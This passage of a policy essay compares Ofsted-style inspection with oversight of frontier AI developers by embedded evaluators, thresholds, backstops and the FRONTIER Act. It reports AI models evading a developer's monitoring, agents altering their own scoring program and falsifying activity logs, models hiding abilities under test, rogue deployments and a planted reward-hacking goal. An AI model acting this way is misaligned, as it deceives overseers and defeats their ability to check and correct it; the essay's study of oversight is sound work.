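OpenAI does well on the number of evaluators, and Transluce's channel to the board committee goes a long way towards meeting the condition on openness. The limits on access and on conversations with staff clearly fall short of the last condition. Evaluators have an interest in asking for more access, but here they also committed to rules on payment and conflicts of interest that could lose them business.

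### How an assessment proceeds

Charnock and colleagues divide the planning of an assessment into seven questions, which they drew from earlier AI evaluations and from inspections in other high-risk industries.

| Question | Possible answers | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the company's AI agents, limits on what the agents can do, or how models behave | At least these three |
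| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | All of them, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after an incident or unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree them all beforehand |
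| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and in time a government body if the company fails to act |

A company would find it hard to stage good behaviour for a year with inspectors continuously present, whereas schools can prepare for a two-day Ofsted visit, a problem Ofsted has never solved. Continuous presence also suits AI developers because their systems change all the time, and a monitoring system that worked in October may miss a new kind of agent in December. The drawback is that inspectors may become too familiar with the company. To guard against this, Charnock and colleagues borrow one precaution from banking, where some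 senior American examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

Once inside, evaluators need something definite to assess. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developer's controls.
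- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

For each claim, an evaluator works out what evidence would disprove it and then looks for that evidence. To test the claim about training, for instance, Apollo might search the records for cases where a model earned a higher score by getting round a restriction. To test the claim about detection, it could hide examples of suspicious reasoning among ordinary transcripts and count how many the monitors catch.

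Assessing specific claims gives readers a clearer result than a general opinion of the company. It also helps protect confidential information, because an evaluator can study private records and publish only whether the claim holds. The weakness is that the developer writes the claims. "Models have not attempted subversion" might pass an assessment only because the logs are too sparse to show an attempt, which is one reason to test the developer's claim about detection as well. Claim-based assessment also misses problems that nobody thought to make a claim about. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be free to look for those too.

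*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much confidence an assessment deserves. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. Transluce's six-week assessment would probably rank near the bottom. METR's work at Anthropic looks stronger because it is ongoing, but it still depends heavily on records that Anthropic keeps and could in principle withhold. Labeling assessments this way would stop a company from presenting a short, friendly review as a full audit.

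### One claim from assertion to finding

A good example of expert assessment is the claim in Anthropic's August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research. Such a doubling is the main condition of Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

METR's staff read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and the company thought that figure more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

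METR then looked for its own evidence. This took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, compared with just over one for a two-day visit by three Ofsted inspectors. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny.

METR's main measurement used an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had climbed this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

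METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI, since a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying chips. It guessed perhaps 80 per cent, with a lot of uncertainty. METR concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

Inside access mattered here because only someone with the private report could know that Anthropic's public statement, though defensible, left out a doubt the company had written down. The public now has to trust METR instead. The evaluators disclose in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible worry about a study of how to speed up AI research, but it means the most important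 evidence will often be the hardest to publish. METR was at least able to describe the important evidence that Anthropic removed, so readers know where the gaps are.

### What assessments have found

The broadest assessment so far is METR's frontier risk report of May 2026, which examined what newly trained models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could get away with inside those companies. METR concluded that models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. In a rogue deployment, a model runs without the company's knowledge or permission, perhaps to obtain more computing power for its own goals.

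Of these three findings, the one about motive is the hardest to establish, because evaluators have to infer what goals a model would pursue in a situation it has not yet faced. They can test whether a model has the skills, and they can attack a monitoring system to look for gaps, as METR's David Rein did inside Anthropic. The Hugging Face break-in two months later supports the finding about opportunity, since models did evade a developer's monitoring. It doesn't settle motive, because a model can break rules to finish its assigned task.

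METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. They could ask how the company had assembled its data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first set had gaps. But Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Investigators on such a visit could easily miss something, even if everyone at the company was helpful.

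Access has nevertheless grown quickly. For a review in 2025, METR relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key Anthropic employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* in 2026, METR had answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public version of the company's report. In both reviews, METR could test the company's reasoning but could ask only about things it already knew to ask about. The faulty monitoring setting was found after a METR staff member went inside the company and tried to break the system.

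These assessments have found real weaknesses, and at least one led a reviewer to disagree publicly with a company. But none shows how many weaknesses the evaluators missed. The Chicago researchers could estimate what their method missed by altering answer sheets themselves, and AI evaluators need a similar check.

### Whether evaluators would agree with each other

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could find a flaw planted in a model. They trained the model to pursue a hidden goal of getting high scores by exploiting errors in the system that graded its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the goal was. The three teams that found it could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the team that failed could only question the model.

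That only weakly supports the case for inside access. If one of the four teams was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The experiment also used a single model with one flaw, and the teams knew there was something to find, which an evaluator at a developer doesn't know.

In July 2025, two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, each published company-wide ratings of leading AI developers.

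| Developer | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

The institute and SaferAI both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they disagreed about whether Google DeepMind was ahead of Meta. The institute graded a wide range of conduct, while SaferAI focused on how companies manage risk, so the disagreement may come from their criteria rather than from careless grading. Both also relied heavily on what companies had published, whereas an inspector would use that material as a starting point.

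METR and Anthropic come closest to two assessors looking at the same confidential evidence. They agreed about the level of risk but differed over whether the models might have crossed the threshold. However, Anthropic was judging itself, and METR had read Anthropic's conclusion before reaching its own. METR's staff may also have disagreed with each other, since Brinsa reports that "most" of those who worked on the assessment thought progress had roughly doubled. METR could help readers by publishing the spread of its staff's individual estimates.

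Unlike Ofsted's paired inspections, none of these comparisons measures how often two trained assessors with the same access independently reach the same verdict. There are too few AI developers to copy Ofsted's design exactly, but a study of AI evaluators could use many small claims instead of many organisations, for example that a monitor catches nine in ten attempts to switch it off. Two teams from different evaluators would assess each claim with the same access, and each would record a verdict of supported, not supported or too little evidence before speaking to the other.

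The study would need many claims. If the teams agreed on 80 per cent of them and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa would be 0.6. With 40 claims, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.35 to 0.85, so agreement might be poor or excellent. With 160 claims, it would run from about 0.48 to 0.72. Five developers could supply 32 claims each, but the true uncertainty would be larger because claims from the same company would resemble each other.

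Two teams could also agree and both be wrong, so a few people at each company should plant known flaws, such as a monitor that does not cover one kind of agent, in copies of real systems. If a team found 14 of 20 planted flaws, its true success rate would probably lie between 46 and 88 per cent. Some copies should contain no planted flaw, to show how often evaluators raise false alarms.

As a much smaller first step, OpenAI could give Apollo and METR the same question and publish both answers, since both will look for misbehaviour connected with its training. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to encourage evaluators to share differences in their findings. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, argued in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If a second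 team can't repeat a test, nobody can tell whether the first result was due to the model or to how the tester ran it.

### Guests of the company

A developer that invites an outside evaluator in can also withdraw the invitation. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would generally treat having lived with or dated the people under audit as a conflict of interest.

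METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the threshold is some evidence against the charge of capture. But disagreeing was fairly easy, because METR also concluded that the risk was low. A harder test will come when an evaluator thinks a model is too dangerous to use and the company stands to lose a lot of money by not using it.

A developer can also limit an evaluator without refusing access outright. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part and decides on each request for more information. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. These rules have legitimate purposes, since a spy could pose as an evaluator and an employee could be mistaken, but they would also let a company keep evaluators away from the people who know most. The best protection in the current terms is disclosure. Transluce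 will report which requests OpenAI declined, and Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so a pattern of refusals would itself be evidence.

Voluntary access also exposes the companies that accept it to legal risk. Charnock and colleagues cite a court order that made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites evaluators could likewise create documents that someone later uses against it, while a rival that refuses avoids that risk. Some proposed laws would remove this advantage by requiring outside assessment. Developers still have a selfish reason to accept scrutiny, since incidents can disrupt their own work. OpenAI reported that the Hugging Face incident brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

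The shortage of experts may be harder to fix than the terms. Apollo has six people at OpenAI and METR has six at Anthropic, whereas Stein and colleagues thought a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of auditing staff. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators to move staff from other work, such as testing models before release, so more scrutiny inside companies could mean less outside them. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but new staff still have to learn how frontier models work and how an assessment of them can go wrong.

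Because the pool of evaluators is small, a blind spot in one evaluator's methods could also affect more than one leading developer at once. METR, for example, now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. But Apollo Research argues that an evaluator that works with several developers can build up skills that none of them would develop alone. Such an evaluator may recognise a failure at one company that it has already seen at another, provided that its confidentiality agreements let it use what it knows.

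Security also constrains growth. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators who work on a developer's own premises and machines have fewer secrets to lose, but they depend more on the developer.

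## Designs that combine measures with judgement

A regulator can use both numbers and inspectors, as most current proposals for frontier AI do. How to divide the work between them depends on how well the lessons from schools apply to AI developers, which differ from schools in several ways. Some of these differences favour inspection, and others favour fixed thresholds.

### Where the comparison with schools breaks down

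The small number of developers favours inspection. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. Two such studies a year at each of five developers would need about six full-time staff, whereas the same effort at every American public school would need roughly 110,000. Having so few developers also makes a threshold harder to set. Officials could follow thousands of schools on either side of a target and see which ones got into trouble, but five companies are too few to show that a threshold is in the wrong place. However, a few inspectors will deal with the same few managers for years, which makes capture more likely.

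Schools change slowly enough for a yearly exam to be useful, but AI models improve so quickly that a capability test can stop working within months, as Anthropic's did. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusion may also become misleading "within days or weeks", and they want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Rapid change is therefore a reason to prefer experts who stay on site over fixed tests or occasional visits. But even people on site can be slow to recognise a problem. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

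A failing school does lasting harm to its pupils, but officials can replace its leaders and learn from the mistake. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, nobody could undo the release. This favours a fixed limit that takes effect before anyone has proved harm, because inspectors who wait for certainty may act too late. For the same reason, a regulator can't find the right limit by trial and error, so it should start with a cautious one and relax it later.

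The shortage of experts is another reason to use thresholds, since checking a compute figure takes much less expertise than inspecting a developer. Ofsted can recruit from hundreds of thousands of teachers, but far fewer people know how to train a frontier model, and many of them work for the developers. Hiring them creates conflicts of interest, and the waiting period that Brundage and colleagues recommend for people moving between developers and their overseers would leave even fewer available.

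A model that recognises a test may hide an ability or behave better than usual, which is a serious weakness of capability thresholds. Compute thresholds avoid this problem because a model's behaviour in a test can't change how many calculations were used to train it. Inspectors can examine what a model did in ordinary use, but only if the records are reliable. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in the OpenAI incident, agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. Inspectors therefore need logs from a separate system that the model can't change.

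### A number decides who is covered

The simplest combination uses a numerical threshold to determine which developers have duties and leaves the rest to experts. Third Way, an American think tank, proposes a version that would use training volume and capability to define which models need an independent evaluation before release. The Institute for Law & AI considers compute thresholds effective for setting a policy's scope, but wants lawmakers to pair them with other tools and have a capable body regularly update which models are covered.

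An inspection threshold saves scarce experts from examining thousands of harmless models, but no expert, however skilled, will examine a dangerous model that falls below it. The regulator should therefore set the threshold low and be able to lower it further as developers learn to do more with less compute.

### A number prompts an inspection

A measure can also be used to trigger an inspection without carrying a penalty itself. In the late 2010s Ofsted used a two-stage method to decide which schools rated good or outstanding to look at more closely. It first used a statistical model to find signs of decline in exam results and other data. Senior inspectors then reviewed a wider range of information, such as complaints from parents, and could bring a school's inspection forward. A bad score could lead to a couple of disrupted days at the school, but it could not lead to the head teacher losing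 their job unless inspectors also found something wrong.

If Campbell was right that people corrupt a number more when more depends on it, schools should game a measure less when it triggers an inspection than when it triggers a sanction. They will still game it somewhat, because they want to avoid inspections. A complicated statistical model is also harder for schools to game than a published pass mark, but it is harder for them to challenge.

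Inspectors who know that an alarm triggered their visit may find the problems they expect. A regulator could reduce this bias by also sending inspectors to some randomly chosen organisations, without telling them which ones those are. The random visits would also show what the alarm misses. Ofsted had no such check on the schools rated outstanding that were exempt from routine inspection.

### A fixed limit forces action

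Inspectors may see a problem and still hesitate to act. In the 1980s, American supervisors let many savings banks that had run out of capital stay open, hoping they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with "prompt corrective action", which requires supervisors to act as a bank's capital ratios fall, whatever they think of its managers.

A bank that drops below the minimum must submit a plan to restore its capital, and the law restricts its growth and dividends. The final limit applies to tangible equity, roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold its physical and financial assets and paid its debts. Once tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of total assets, supervisors normally have 90 days to put the bank under outside control, unless they document why another course would work better. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets and $5 billion in tangible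 equity. A loss of $3.1 billion leaves it with $96.9 billion in assets and $1.9 billion in tangible equity, a ratio of just under 2 per cent, so the 90 days begin.

The rule's main weakness is that a bank's capital often falls only after the bank is already in trouble. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2011 that the rule had not prevented heavy losses to the deposit insurance fund. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as "well capitalized" shortly before it failed in March 2023, because its capital ratios left out most of the losses on its bonds.

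Judgement without a binding limit has failed too. Credit Suisse's supervisor had worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023. An American-style limit on capital would probably not have helped, since the bank still met its capital requirements days before it collapsed. Such a limit works only if the measure behind it worsens early enough for the supervisor to act, and nobody has a measure like that for the danger of an AI model. A regulator could instead bar a developer from taking the next step until experts have finished a specified review.

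The hypothetical inspectors and metric from earlier, applied to 1,000 organisations of which 100 are unsafe, show how an alarm and a backstop differ. If the metric is an alarm, it only prompts inspections, and an organisation faces sanctions only when both the metric and the inspectors flag it. If the metric is a backstop, a flag from either is enough. The table assumes that their errors are independent. It gives losses in units of F, the loss from a false alarm, and M is the loss from a miss.

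| Design | Unsafe organisations caught | False alarms | Cost if M = 10F | Cost if M = 100F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection alone | 70 | 135 | 435 | 3,135 |
| Metric prompts inspection, no gaming | 63 | 7 | 377 | 3,707 |
| Metric prompts inspection, 30% gaming | 44 | 7 | 566 | 5,597 |
| Inspection with backstop, no gaming | 97 | 173 | 203 | 473 |
| Inspection with backstop, 30% gaming | 89 | 173 | 284 | 1,283 |

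Using the metric as an alarm to trigger inspections cuts visits from 1,000 to 135 if no organisation games it. But inspectors never visit an organisation that games it successfully. A coverage line has the same weakness. Gaming does less damage to a backstop because inspectors still visit every organisation, which is practical with five developers. A real backstop would be set at a more extreme level than the one used here, so it would catch fewer unsafe organisations and raise fewer false alarms.

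### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for American legislation on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development but wants to slow it enough to manage the risks. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train or internally use a new frontier model. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the model, and embedded evaluators would examine the company's safety practices. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the government could block releases and internal training runs through a defined process meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

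These parts of the plan rely on expert judgement, but Amodei adds two limits. One is a waiting period before a developer can use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. METR needed more than 77 days to study the company's research speed, so in 14 days evaluators could run tests they had already prepared but would struggle to investigate anything unexpected. The wait works as a backstop because nobody has to prove danger to start it, although somebody must still decide which models are "significantly" more capable.

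The other limit would apply across the industry. In September Amodei considered capping companies' compute for research into new capabilities. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that he now prefers to have a qualified agency block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Such a rule would reward a company for making its model safer, whereas a compute cap would slow all companies regardless of how careful they are. But the rule relies on the kind of measurement that became unclear at Anthropic, where people had to decide whether uncertain evidence met the company's own threshold. An agency would make that decision more independently, but the evidence would still be uncertain.

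OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes these as "common limits" that each company would commit not to cross until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Development would stop at the limit, and experts would judge when it could continue. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit while later training made its model much more capable. Parekh adds that OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on the same day as Amodei but named no government role or means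 of enforcement.

Some critics think Amodei's plan would slow development too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. If so, a wait of two or three months could let evaluators check a model but would not give researchers enough time to learn how to control much stronger ones.

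### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

In other proposals, the government sets safety goals and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to judge whether developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets". Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a voluntary version in which certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* also proposes a voluntary scheme, in which companies would gain a trusted certificate and more legal clarity. Connecticut enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers in 2026, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, while a similar bill failed in California.

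Supporters writing in Fortune (2026) argue that other industries already work this way, and that Boeing would not be allowed to decide by itself whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly. The 737 MAX, which Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, weakens that example. Boeing did its own checks on the plane with the regulator's permission, and 346 people died in two crashes.

The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest American developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that its sponsors introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 and that one of them said it focused on a "handful of companies". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, each adding duties to those of the tiers below it.

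| Tier | Coverage line | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit of compliance |
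| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Retain a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. It would have to decide whether a developer's precautions ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Nobody can reliably measure those benefits or that risk, and a very useful model could pass this test even if it were very dangerous.

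Under the bill, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days after a full finding. The bill does not require the Secretary to act, and no other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds, so the danger could remain if the Secretary hesitated. American banking law, by contrast, requires supervisors to act unless they can justify another course.

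A different proposal would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before developers release them, but delay would again favour release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the center could not block a model, and that a developer could release it if the center missed its deadline. A staff shortage would then weaken the rule without anyone intending it.

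Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act but finds two gaps in the thresholds that determine which developers it covers. A company that had spent well over $10 billion but had no revenue would escape verification, because a developer must meet both financial tests to count as "very large". Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less compute.

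The bill may not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but that none had reached the floor. Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress meets in January lapses, and its supporters have to introduce it again.

### Who chooses the referee

LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, so a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likewise has developers engage their own independent evaluator. LawAI would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money when they judged a company safe. One of LawAI's staff, Charlie Bullock, nevertheless called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

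King replies that the Commerce Department would license only verifiers that were independent of their clients, and could withdraw the licence of any that did biased or shoddy work. Verifiers would also have reputations to protect. They would send each six-monthly assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it hard for the developer to hide a bad result. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

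Sending the assessment to both at once is a useful safeguard. Reputation is a weaker one. King also says that no developer wants a verifier known for being slow, and a thorough verifier may well be slow. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts despite having a reputation to protect. The threat to withdraw a licence may not be very credible, because if three verifiers served five developers, officials could not easily close one without leaving some developer unassessed.

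An insurer can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one a hundred times worse. Brundage and colleagues also note that insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, which suggests that some don't want to cover them.

A simpler remedy is to let developers pay but have somebody else choose the verifier. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a version of this in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. They randomly assigned auditors to some industrial plants, paid the auditors from a central pool and had others recheck their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors.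 But it suggests that the flaw LawAI identifies is serious and that a regulator can fix it without abandoning private verifiers.

### A contract with the power to stop

Amodei's plan and the FRONTIER Act need Congress to act, but Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a stop power that could start with a contract. Participating developers would pay into a fund that an independent body would use to place supervisors inside each company. A supervisor's concern would go to a senior manager, then the board, then the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. Finally, a person who did not report to the chief executive could stop any action on a short published list. The list might include starting a training run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set capability level, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment.

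These thresholds determine when the supervisor may reject a decision, but the supervisor must still be willing to do so. The Credit Suisse case shows that a supervisor may have a strong power and never use it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues come closer to a backstop with their proposal for two published clocks, one recording how long a model took to build and the other how long an independent team took to check it. The developer would also commit in advance to what the team must finish before the next step. The clocks alone would not show whether a model was safe, since the length of a review does not determine its quality. The commitment could force a pause, but somebody would still have to decide whether the review was complete. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that rules "relocate" discretion rather than eliminate it.

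Companies could sign such a contract without waiting for a legislature, but they could also refuse, or negotiate a list of triggers that never applied to them. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise the second danger and think the arrangement would need a law to last.

### A model just under the line

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under a threshold of 10²⁶. It invites two teams of evaluators to study the model. One team thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that releasing it would lead to a serious attack, and the other puts the chance at 1 per cent.

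If the compute threshold determines which models the law covers, the teams' disagreement has no legal effect. The developer can accept the more optimistic team's assessment and release the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could not suspend it even if both teams were alarmed, because the emergency power applies only to models above 10²⁶ operations. That could change quickly, because the bill also counts substantial later modifications. Another 5 × 10²⁴ operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.01 × 10²⁶, above the threshold.

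A threshold that only prompts an inspection can be set much lower, because a false alarm does little harm. With an alarm at 5 × 10²⁵, the regulator's inspectors would already be examining the model. They could ask why the evaluation teams disagreed, and perhaps find that one had used better tools. They could also check planning documents to see whether the developer had deliberately stopped just short of the line. But the inspectors might end up as divided as the evaluation teams, and unless the regulator had the power to hold the model, the developer could release it while they argued.

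A backstop could determine what happens while the dispute continues. For example, if any qualified team put the chance of a serious attack above 5 per cent, the developer might be barred from releasing the model until a third team had investigated. The 10 per cent estimate would then delay this model's release, regardless of the regulator's view or how little compute was used in training.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose that holding the model back prevents the harm, and that a wrongful release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay. If F is the loss from a needless delay, the optimistic team's estimate gives an expected loss of 0.01 × 100F, or F, for release and 0.99F for delay. Delay is narrowly better even on that estimate, so the two teams would make the same decision despite disagreeing about the risk. If a wrongful release were only 50 times as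 bad, release would be better on the optimistic estimate, while delay would still be better on the pessimistic one.

The backstop would also give the developer a strong reason to invite only evaluators who tend to give low estimates. If the developer chose both teams, it might never receive the 10 per cent estimate, so the backstop would work only if somebody else chose at least one team.
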